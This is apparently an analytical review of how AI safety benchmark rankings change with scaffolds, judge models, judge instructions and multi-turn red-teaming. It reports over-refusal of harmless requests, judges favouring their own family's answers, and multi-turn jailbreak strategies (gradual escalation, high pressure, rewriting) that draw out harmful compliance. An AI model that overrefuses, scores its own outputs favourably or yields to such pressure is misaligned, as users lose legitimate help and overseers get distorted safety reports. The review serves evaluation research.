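Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Under the plan, an average change counted as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lay within 2 percentage points of zero. After preregistering, Gringras added Mistral Large 2 and replaced the original sycophancy questions, which turned out to test factual knowledge about AI.

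### Average effects

ReAct and the critic each lowered the average safety rate by 0.8 points, which counts as negligible under the plan. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. The averages for the single benchmarks vary much more:

| Change from direct call (points) | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
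| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic's overall effect is small only because a loss on BBQ cancels gains elsewhere. The critic made models too hesitant. Their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when a BBQ passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage was ambiguous.

The map-reduce gain on XSTest and OR-Bench is also mixed. Models refused fewer requests under map-reduce, and they should answer three quarters of the requests in this set. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of the harmless requests with direct calls and 37.1% with map-reduce. But Llama 4's refusal rate on the harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

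### Changes in the overall ranking

Adding each model's published change to its direct score gives these overall safety rates:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
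| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 4 ranks last with direct calls and third with map-reduce. Its own score rises by only 0.9 points, and it climbs because the scores of the models above it fall. Its lead over Mistral and GPT-5.2 under map-reduce is about one standard error, so it could easily have ranked fifth.

The reversal between Llama and DeepSeek is much better supported. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, which need no judge model, DeepSeek leads Llama by 71.3% to 63.4% with direct calls and trails it by 48.1% to 62.4% with map-reduce. If the questions are independent, these gaps are about 5.5 and 9.5 standard errors. Correcting for all 45 possible comparisons (15 pairs of models and three scaffolds) raises the Gail-Simon threshold to only about 3.1 standard errors. Many BBQ questions share a template,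 which weakens the evidence, but the result would still pass the test unless this reduced the effective sample to less than a third of its size.

Gemini's average is not comparable with the others because it leaves out sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores. Gringras discarded Gemini's sycophancy records after finding that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. Without sycophancy, Opus scores about 94% with direct calls and 79% with map-reduce, which puts it about 4 points ahead of Gemini with direct calls and 12 points behind with map-reduce. The published averages do not show this reversal.

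These gaps are roughly 5 and 11 standard errors, but the first may be partly an artefact. Much of Opus's lead on direct questions comes from XSTest and OR-Bench, where a limit of 1,024 tokens (short chunks of text) may have cut off some of Gemini's answers. The final call used at least 1,000 tokens in 695 of the 1,656 logged Gemini responses on this set. On BBQ and TruthfulQA alone, Opus's lead on direct questions falls to about 2 points, or 2.5 standard errors.

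The overall ranking has also changed between versions of the study. In a policy brief from February 2026, Gringras reported a direct score of 79.2% for Llama 4, which tied it with Gemini for second place. In the October revision, Llama 4 is last. This is a reason to wait for an independent replication before using this table to choose a model.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Scaffolds had their most divergent effects on the sycophancy questions:

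| Resisted the user's opinion | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The changes nearly cancel, so the average moves by less than half a point. Gringras stresses the 35.6-point difference between the changes for Opus and Llama. Opus does worse under map-reduce and Llama does better, but their order does not reverse. Opus's lead shrinks from 38 points to 2.4.

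Opus falls from first of the five with direct calls to third under map-reduce, behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral. Mistral's lead over Opus is only 1.2 points, well within chance. GPT-5.2's lead is 13.6 points, or 4.4 standard errors, so it is clearly less sycophantic than Opus under map-reduce. Opus's 6.5-point lead over GPT-5.2 with direct calls is less certain. It would pass the Gail-Simon test (p ≈ 0.02) if the pair had been named in advance, but not after a correction for ten pairs. In the smaller format experiment, GPT-5.2 was ahead of Opus on multiple choice.

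ReAct and the critic left the order of all five models on sycophancy exactly as it was with direct calls.

### What the workers do not see

Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs on three of the models. Answer options appeared in 75 of the original questions, but they reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers. Almost all the workers therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options they had not received.

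Losing the answer options cannot fully explain why map-reduce lowered scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, because models scored higher on both without options in the format experiment. DeepSeek, for example, picked the biased answer to 2.7% of ambiguous BBQ questions with direct calls and 28.9% with map-reduce, even though nearly all free-text answers to BBQ questions were safe. Scores may have fallen under map-reduce because each worker receives only a fragment of the question, whereas a model answering in free text receives all of it.

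To measure how much the missing options mattered, Gringras ran a version of map-reduce that gave them to every worker, with a note to take them into account. Five models answered 100 questions from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA:

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
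| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The share recovered is the gain from restoring the options divided by the original loss. For Opus it is 29 answers out of 32. The estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 67% for GPT-5.2. The note to the workers may also have helped, so the options may not account for all of the gain.

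Restoring the options also brings back most of the original ranking. Under ordinary map-reduce, Llama overtakes both Mistral and DeepSeek. With the options restored, Mistral moves back ahead of Llama, and Llama's lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 42 answers to 2. So the study's best-supported reversal seems to depend largely on a detail of how one program passes text between calls. It is unclear why Llama gains nothing. It had lost only 15 answers, and the confidence interval for its gain runs from −6 to +6 points.

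Two further checks support this explanation. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered their scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points, so longer reasoning alone does not cause the loss. Gringras also tested a version of map-reduce from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. This version gives each worker the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 with Gringras's.

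None of these checks covered sycophancy, so they do not explain why Opus fell and Llama rose on that benchmark. In the sycophancy test, the final call includes the user's opinion and all the options, as a direct call does. One possible explanation is that the models differ in how much of the user's stated views they pass on to the workers.

### Unreadable answers

The scoring program can grade a multiple-choice answer only if it can find a letter in it. Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and scaffolds made them more common for some models. For Opus, their share rose from 0.3% with direct calls to 5.7% with map-reduce. Excluding unreadable answers reduces Opus's loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7 and turns Gemini's 1.6-point loss with ReAct into a 0.6-point gain.

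How unreadable answers are counted can also change the ranking. Under map-reduce, Llama leads Mistral by 62.4% to 60.5% if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but trails it by 62.9% to 63.2% if they are left out. The reversal between Llama and DeepSeek occurs either way.

The rule for finding the letter also affects some models more than others. Llama tends to discuss several options before it settles on one, so Gringras's program takes the last letter it finds. This rule raised Llama's accuracy on one set of BBQ questions from 76.7% to 93.0% and made little difference to the other models. A team that had not read Llama's answers might have reported that Llama was far more biased than the other models.

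Opus 4.6 helped to build the testing software, so details such as prompt wording and the rules for reading answers could suit its habits. Dropping Opus from the analysis reduces the average map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer significant. The differences between models in their response to scaffolds remain highly significant. Opus had the largest overall loss under map-reduce. Software that suited Opus only in direct calls would produce this result by raising the score it fell from, although software that favoured Opus everywhere would not be expected to. The reversal between Llama and DeepSeek does not involve Opus's scores, though it was measured with the same software.

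### A worse product or a less safe model

A company that ran Gringras's map-reduce program on this mix of questions would get about one more unsafe or wrong answer for every 14 questions. This does not show that the model's disposition has changed, because a worker that is not given the option "cannot be determined" may have misunderstood the task.

If working as part of an agent made Opus more willing to stereotype people, the company might need another model. But if the program loses part of the question, the company can repair the program. Doing so for Opus recovered nearly all of the score it had lost on BBQ and TruthfulQA.

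Few real users send multiple-choice questions, so the exact fault Gringras found may be rare in practice, but similar faults are easy to imagine. If a traveller asks for a week of dinner plans and mentions a nut allergy, the scaffold might give each evening to a different worker without passing on the allergy. A model that repeats such details when it splits a task would look safer than one that leaves them out, even if both would handle the allergy equally well in a direct call.

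### Unequal setups on ARC-AGI-3

Gringras tested every model with every scaffold, although Gemini's sycophancy results are missing. Comparisons of newer models are often less even. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests capability, not safety. Models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, a provider adapter, uses features the model's developer designed for it. For OpenAI's models, the adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

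Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives figures for later models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapter, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard setup:

| | Standard | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | ? |

Astra is 19 points ahead when each model's best score is compared, but Fable leads by 11 points when both use the same setup. Fable's score with an adapter for Anthropic's models is missing, so we can't tell whether adapters help Astra in particular or help every model. The score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%, which suggests that the benefit is not specific to OpenAI.

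ARC Prize's *Results* now seems to include Fable's missing adapter score. It lists 97.72% for Fable without naming the setup, but its 97.46% for Argon matches Argon's adapter score, so Fable's figure probably comes from an adapter too. If so, the order reverses, but GPT-6 Astra leads by only 2.3 points with the adapter. Astra's adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, so a gap of this size near the maximum score is weak evidence that Astra is better.

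A similar dispute over the two companies' models had arisen in July 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported official ARC-AGI-3 scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed Sol's low score to the official setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

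According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed on this basis that Sol beat Opus 5. But 38.3% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's official 30.2%, because Sol did better on the public games even with the official setup. ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. OpenAI objected that a uniform setup can still be unequal if it removes something one model has been trained to rely on.

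Both sides have a point, because the two setups measure different things. A buyer who will run several companies' models inside the same simple program needs the standard scores. A buyer who will use each model through its developer's own tools needs the adapter scores for every model on the shortlist. ARC Prize has said it will report both from now on and label each.

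## Who scores the answers, and by what instructions

Answer formats and scaffolds change what a model writes. The choice of scorer can change a ranking even when every response stays the same.

Suppose two models each respond to 100 harmful requests. Model A gives 5 clearly harmful responses and 20 borderline ones, and model B gives 12 clearly harmful responses and 4 borderline ones. A lenient judge that passes every borderline response counts 5 harmful responses from model A and 12 from model B. A strict judge that fails every borderline response counts 25 and 16. The ranking reverses even though each judge applies the same standard to both models.

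A judge's scores can also depend on features unrelated to harm, such as a response's length, its style or an opening apology. Model families differ in these features, so a judge that scores apologetic responses higher will favour a family that apologises often. A judge may also favour responses from its own family. Scoring a response higher because it apologises is an error, whereas a buyer can reasonably choose either standard for borderline responses.

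### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the judge's instructions matter. Six models answered each of the 400 requests in HarmBench once. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2 and GLM-5. Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response 12 times, each time with differently worded instructions.

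Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions. In half of them, the judge had to break a response into separate claims and assess each one, and in the other half it had to give a single overall verdict. Within each half, three versions gave the judge the role of an experienced safety expert and three only described the task. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

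| Share of responses judged harmful | Lowest of 12 wordings | Highest of 12 wordings | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

Across the 12 wordings, DeepSeek's harmful rate varied by 24.2 points and GPT-4.1's by only 2.1. The gap between the two models was 10.1 points under the wording that gave DeepSeek its lowest rate and 32.3 points under the one that gave it its highest. The wording greatly changed the size of the gap but not the ranking, since GPT-4.1 was safer under all 12. The gap also grew in log odds, from about 1.5 to 2.4, so GPT-4.1's near-zero harmful rate does not explain the increase.

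Very small changes in the wording of the judge's instructions had large effects. The judge rated 21.1% of DeepSeek's responses harmful when its instructions began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and 35.1% when they began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". The messages that followed had the same structure and the same definition of harm, though their wording may have differed slightly too. Rewording the instructions without changing whether the judge had an expert role or assessed claims one by one moved a model's rate by 10.8 points on average, compared with 13.4 points across all 12 wordings. The role and the claim-by-claim method mattered much less than the wording.

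Most of the change came from copyright requests. The harmful rate on these 100 requests varied by 39.6 points, averaged over the models, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so it could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the models' average rate changed. Zhang suggests that the harm in these responses is open to interpretation, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. The definition of harm probably made this worse, because a page of song lyrics may infringe copyright, but it is hard to say whether it counts as "actionable information". A slight change in the judge's instructions could therefore shift its verdicts in the same direction on dozens of requests.

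A buyer who does not care about copyright could therefore leave out those requests and get a much steadier result. The harassment requests gave the steadiest results, with no harmful responses under any wording, but only because they were so easy that they did not distinguish between the models.

A wording that makes Sonnet strict could make another judge lenient. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) gave four judges the same texts in 27 languages and varied the instructions in nine ways. The judges scored the quality of translations, summaries and answers, not safety. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised one judge's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32. The interaction between judge and instructions explained 5.6% of the variation in scores, compared with only 1.2% for the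 instructions alone.

### How often the ranking really changed

The ranking of the six models was much more stable than their rates. The average Kendall's tau between two wordings was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so changing the wording changed the order of less than one pair on average. DeepSeek came last under every wording and MiniMax came first or tied for first, so the changes were among the models in between.

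Zhang also drew 1,000 sets of requests at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and checked which pairs of models changed order between wordings in each set. GLM-5 and Sonnet changed order in 83.6% of the sets, Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%, GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 55.8%, and GPT-4.1 and MiniMax in 51.5%.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of wording. Nearly tied models can change places by chance, and each of the 12 wordings gives them another chance to do so. In the original results, GPT-4.1 never had a higher harmful rate than Kimi, and MiniMax never had a higher rate than GPT-4.1, though each pair tied once when rounded to one decimal place. The measure still counts both pairs as reversed more than half the time.

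Even Sonnet and GLM-5, the least stable pair, show little sign of a true reversal. Sonnet had a lower harmful rate than GLM-5 under nine wordings, the same rate under one, and a higher rate under the other two, by 1.8 and 0.2 points. If the responses are independent, the larger of these two gaps is about 0.7 standard errors, far below the 1.645 that the Gail-Simon test requires. Giving both models the same requests makes the comparison more precise, but it would have to cut the standard error by more than half for the gap to reach that threshold. Kimi and Sonnet also changed places under one wording, by 0.6 points.

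GLM-5's results also include two figures for its variation across wordings that cannot both describe the same data. The main results give 18.6 points, while a check on how to count unreadable verdicts gives about 6.

Sonnet judged its own responses as well as the other models'. If it was equally lenient towards its own responses under every wording, that would not affect the comparison between wordings, but it could raise Sonnet's rank. That rank is also uncertain because the two least stable pairs both include Sonnet. Zhang also had no human labels, so the study cannot show which wording produces the most accurate scores.

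In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 wordings equally among three judges, Sonnet, MiniMax M2 and GLM-5, and the average tau fell to 0.74, or about two pairs in a different order. This suggests that rankings are less stable when the judge changes too, but the design doesn't separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording. GLM-5 found 14.2% of responses harmful on average, against 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax. But GLM-5 was probably more lenient than Sonnet, because it received the four wordings that had made Sonnet strictest in the first experiment, where Sonnet's average with them was 17.0%.

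### Keywords instead of a judge

A cheaper way to score refusals is to search for typical phrases, such as "I can't help with that". Gringras did this in an early version of the scaffold study, contrary to the preregistered plan, and later rescored the responses with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

The two methods often disagreed. Over 11,622 responses, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Flash and a second judge, Opus 4.6, agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.86. But when GPT-5.2 rescored a sample of about 50 of these responses, kappa was 0.49, so even capable judges may not always agree so well.

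Gringras then compared five exploratory findings under both methods and concluded that the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of them:

- Map-reduce reduced wrongful refusals by 15.3 points according to the keywords and by 13.7 according to the judge. This was the only finding that stayed much the same.
- A fall of 28.6 points in a measure of three-way agreement disappeared completely.
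- A change of −14.2 points in DeepSeek's results on borderline requests became +3.6.
- The rate at which sub-calls appeared to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- The keywords sorted three models into three distinct types of safety behaviour. With the judge, the models still differed on clear-cut requests but were much more alike on borderline ones.

According to Gringras, keyword scorers wrongly count agents' long reasoning as partial compliance. A keyword scorer could therefore rank a wordy model below a terse one even if both refused the same requests. The comparison does not show this, because none of the five findings is a ranking of models. But two of them concern differences between models or the behaviour of a single model, and the keyword scorer would have misrepresented both.

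### Apologies and other surface features

Judges also have weaknesses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges by adding features that should not affect a response's safety. In one example, a model had written ten posts claiming that aircraft spray the public with secret chemicals. The researchers added an apology and a refusal at the top and kept all ten posts.

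Judges should have rated the two versions of a response, one with an apology and one without, as equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the version with the apology. Its net preference was 97 on a scale from −100 (always chose the version without the apology) to 100 (always chose the version with it). GPT-4o scored 83, and the larger Llama 3 model scored 66. Cohere's Command R tended to choose the version without the apology, scoring −49, while the larger Command R Plus was almost neutral.

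This is an extreme test, because the two responses were otherwise identical. The researchers also ran a more realistic test, in which the judge compared responses from two different models and every response from one of them began with an apology. The apologies raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and lowered it by 8 points with Command R. Switching judges could therefore shift a comparison by up to 23 points if one model always apologised and the other never did. Real models differ less, so the shift would usually be smaller, but it could still reverse a close result.

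Other features had less effect in the realistic test. A longer version of the same response changed the win rate by at most 2 points, contrary to the common belief that judges prefer long answers. False references to authoritative sources did not change the win rate with some judges and lowered it by up to 8 points with others. The order in which the judge saw the two responses had the largest effect, up to 29 points, but testers can cancel this out by running each comparison in both orders.

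Judges that agreed more with human raters were not necessarily less sensitive to these features. In a test set where most safe responses contain an apology, a judge can match the human raters by looking for apologies, but it will then misjudge models that refuse without one. Combining several judges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

All 11 judges are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. HarmBench and similar tests also have the judge score one response at a time, so the effects may differ in size there. Still, the experiment shows that changing the judge can turn a model's habit from an advantage into a disadvantage.

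### Judges that score their own answers

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models judge one another and themselves. Every judge scored every response, so differences between the judges cannot come from differences in what they read. One of the two tests, MT-Bench, consists of 80 general questions with a follow-up each, and judges score the answers from 1 to 10. These are the average scores of the three best models:

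| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | 7.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | 9.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | 9.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | 7.96 |

GPT-5.2 comes first only when it is the judge. Changing only the judge reverses its order with Claude. GPT-5.2 scores itself 0.76 points above Claude, while Llama scores Claude 0.25 points above GPT-5.2. These gaps are about 8 and 4 standard errors, based on the published confidence intervals. The reversal is well supported because both gaps pass the Gail-Simon test, even after correcting for the 100 combinations of two models and two judges, which raises the threshold to about 3.3 standard errors.

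The reversal depends on how GPT-5.2 judged its own answers. If we exclude every case in which a judge compares itself with a rival, no reversal among these three models passes the test, so self-preference is the most likely cause. But not every judge clearly preferred itself. Claude put Gemini first, and Qwen, the weakest of the five models, gave itself and Gemini the same top score, 8.02.

The other test, MindEval, simulates conversations with people who need mental health support and scores empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness together on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the five judges ranked all five models in the same order, with Claude first and GPT-5.2 second. The fifth, Qwen, scored GPT-5.2 0.18 points above Claude. Claude scored itself 1.45 points above GPT-5.2, while Llama, GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored it 0.16 to 0.77 points above. Self-preference seems to have enlarged Claude's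 lead without changing the order that most other judges gave, which is an ordinal interaction.

The rankings may have been steadier on MindEval partly because the models' scores were further apart. On MT-Bench, the averages over all five judges were 8.75 for Gemini, 8.72 for GPT-5.2 and 8.61 for Claude, so a small bias was enough to change the leader. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that detailed scoring criteria reduce the influence of a judge's taste in style.

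Collecting more responses reduces chance errors but does not correct a judge's bias. When Zhu and colleagues picked one judge at random to score everything on MT-Bench, the top model differed from the full panel's choice about half the time, however many responses the judge scored. They recommend rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the responses, which costs no more than using a single judge. With five verdicts per question, rotation reduced how often the top model differed from the panel's choice from 51% to 20%. With 50 verdicts, the rate fell to 0.2%.

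Rotation recovers the panel's opinion, which may be wrong. If every judge rewards the same irrelevant feature, the bias remains. A panel can also be unfair to models from families with no judge on it. If each judge on a panel of five added half a point to its own family's scores, a family with one judge would gain 0.1 points on average, and a family with none would gain nothing.

The same question arises for Gringras, whose judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the refusals of Gemini 3 Pro, a model from the same family. Any favouritism was too weak to put Gemini first, since Opus 4.6 scored higher overall with direct calls when both were compared on the same benchmarks.

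### When the right answer is known

Some researchers think using judges can make rankings more stable. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that models are less sensitive to the wording of a question than earlier studies suggested, and that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A program that accepts only the letter B may mark a model wrong for writing out the correct option in full. If a new wording leads one model to write full sentences but doesn't change how another responds, their ranking can change even though both still answer correctly.

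The researchers put questions from six benchmarks to up to seven models in 12 wordings and scored most of the answers twice, once with conventional rules and once with a judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under the rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. The standard deviation was 28 points under the rules and half a point with the judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between wordings, which is 1 when the order is identical, rose from 0.30 with the rules to 0.92 with the judge.

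The improvement was smaller on GPQA, a set of harder questions about science. The correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50, so their order still depended a good deal on the wording. On a set of mathematics problems, the scoring program worked as well as the judge, with a correlation of about 0.96 for either method, because the program could recognise different ways of writing the same answer.

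Human raters supported the main conclusion. They checked 600 answers from each benchmark (50 questions in all 12 wordings), and their majority verdicts closely matched those of the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For 73% of the questions, one model's answers were either all right or all wrong across the wordings. Using GPT-4o mini as the judge instead made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge.

These results do not contradict Zhang's, because Hua and colleagues varied the question given to the tested model, while Zhang varied the judge's instructions. All six benchmarks that Hua and colleagues used also have known answers, in science, reading comprehension, mathematics or general knowledge. Their judge received the correct answer and only had to check whether the model's answer meant the same thing. A HarmBench judge has no correct answer to compare against and must determine what counts as harmful.

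The argument therefore applies best to safety tests with an answer key, such as BBQ and TruthfulQA. It fits the scaffold study, where the rule for finding the chosen letter mattered a lot for Llama 4 and hardly at all for the other models. But rigid scoring does not always make rankings less stable. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found that three small models kept the same order on TruthfulQA in all 12 setups that scored the probabilities the models gave to each option. Hua and colleagues consider this scoring method rigid.

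## Longer conversations and more realistic tests

Many safety tests send a model one message and score its reply. But people often push back when a chatbot refuses, and companies let agents work for hours on real files and networks. A test that copies these conditions should better predict how models behave in use, and it may rank them differently.

### Four rounds of pressure

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested how GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to a patient who keeps pushing. Each conversation began with one of 466 health questions, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound. After the model's first reply, GPT-4o-mini played the patient and wrote three follow-up messages meant to draw out harmful advice. It chose its own tactics, such as claiming an emergency, based on the conversation so far. GPT-4o-mini also judged each reply. Neither tested model had a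 system prompt, the standing instructions that a company normally gives its chatbot.

| Unsafe replies | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The difference at the first turn is not significant (p = 0.43). By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate is 19 times Claude's.

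The gap grows by 71.7 points, which is a very large interaction but not a reversal, because Claude was never behind GPT-4.1-mini. Its 3-point lead at the first turn could be due to chance. A buyer who saw only the first turn would have concluded that the models were about equally safe and probably taken the cheaper one, which could be a bad choice.

The 19-fold figure depends on scoring each turn separately, but a patient who receives dangerous advice at turn 1 still has it if Claude refuses at turn 4. If we instead count conversations with at least one unsafe reply, GPT-4.1-mini's rate is at most about three times Claude's, because Claude's is at least 31.8%. Claude would still rank as safer, since its rate cannot exceed 74.7%, the sum of its rates for the four turns, while GPT-4.1-mini's is at least 78.8%.

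About half of the attacker's second messages to GPT-4.1-mini only restated the request, yet most of the model's replies were unsafe by then. As the pressure continued, the share of Claude's replies that openly identified the manipulation rose from 0.9% of first replies to 38.8% of fourth replies.

The two models received the same first message but different later ones, because the attacker adapted to each reply. The attacker could build on an unsafe reply, which may have widened the gap. When the attacker followed a fixed script instead, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate at turn 4 was 58.6%. Sheoran and Hao report no fixed-script results for Claude, so the gap with identical messages is unknown.

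They also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker against itself. The attacking Claude refused to write 7.9% of the second messages, 32.2% of the third and 53.9% of the fourth. The software passed these refusals to the tested model as if the patient had written them, so the unsafe rates at turns 3 and 4 of that run are close to meaningless. The 19-fold comparison does not have this problem, because its attacker, GPT-4o-mini, never refused in 1,398 messages.

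Still, in the second turn, Claude gave unsafe replies 49.4% of the time against the Claude attacker and 28.3% against GPT-4o-mini, so a better attacker might narrow Claude's lead over GPT-4.1-mini. Sheoran and Hao did not test the Claude attacker on GPT-4.1-mini. Results from one small model and one larger model, both now superseded, are also weak evidence about the Claude and GPT families in general.

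### Ten turns and five strategies

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 harmful goals. GPT-4o played the attacker, with up to ten turns per goal, and GPT-5.2 judged the responses. An attack succeeded if the model fully complied at any turn, even if it later refused.

The attacker used three basic strategies. In gradual escalation, it began with harmless questions and moved slowly towards the goal. In the high-pressure strategy, it used urgency and false authority from the start. In the rewriting strategy, it sent a new version of the request each time, and the tested model saw none of the earlier attempts. The researchers also sent each goal once as a plain request:

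| Full compliance | Plain request | Gradual escalation | High pressure | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 13% | 0% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 27% | 9% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 28% | 27% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.0% | 34% | 25% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.5% | 50% | 31% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.5% | 20% | 72% | 79% |

The other two strategies were versions of gradual escalation and high pressure in which the messages alternated between text, images and, for models that accept them, audio and video. Switching formats did not reliably make the attacks more successful, and it barely changed the order of the models. Claude had the lowest compliance rate under all five strategies.

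Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Flash swap ranks between gradual escalation and high pressure. Under gradual escalation, Qwen2.5-Omni complied 20% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 50%. Under high pressure, the rates were 72% and 31%. If the goals are independent, these gaps are about 6.6 and 9.0 standard errors. Both are well above the Gail-Simon threshold, which rises to about 3.4 after correcting for every combination of two models and two strategies.

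The reversal also doesn't depend on how the judge separates full from partial compliance. Human reviewers agreed with only 58% of its full-compliance verdicts in a sample, mainly because the distinction is hard to make. If partial compliance counts too, Qwen2.5-Omni still does better under gradual escalation (67% compliance against 84%) and worse under high pressure (80% against 45%).

Most of the disagreement between strategies comes from Qwen2.5-Omni. Kendall's tau between the gradual-escalation and high-pressure rankings is 0.33 for all six models and 0.8 without it. The other five models keep the same order under all three text strategies, except that GPT-4o and Qwen3-Omni, which are never more than 6 points apart, swap places.

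Qwen2.5-Omni also reverses rank with its successor, Qwen3-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni complied 14 points less often under gradual escalation and 47 points more often under high pressure. The 14-point gap is 3.2 standard errors, just short of the corrected significance threshold. Both models come from Alibaba, so if the reversal is real, it could not have been predicted from the developer alone.

Qwen2.5-Omni ranks first on plain requests but last, by a wide margin, under the high-pressure strategy. It complied with 1 plain request out of 200, compared with 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is fairly good evidence that the order of these two models reverses between a one-turn test and a ten-turn test, but it depends on only 14 compliant responses.

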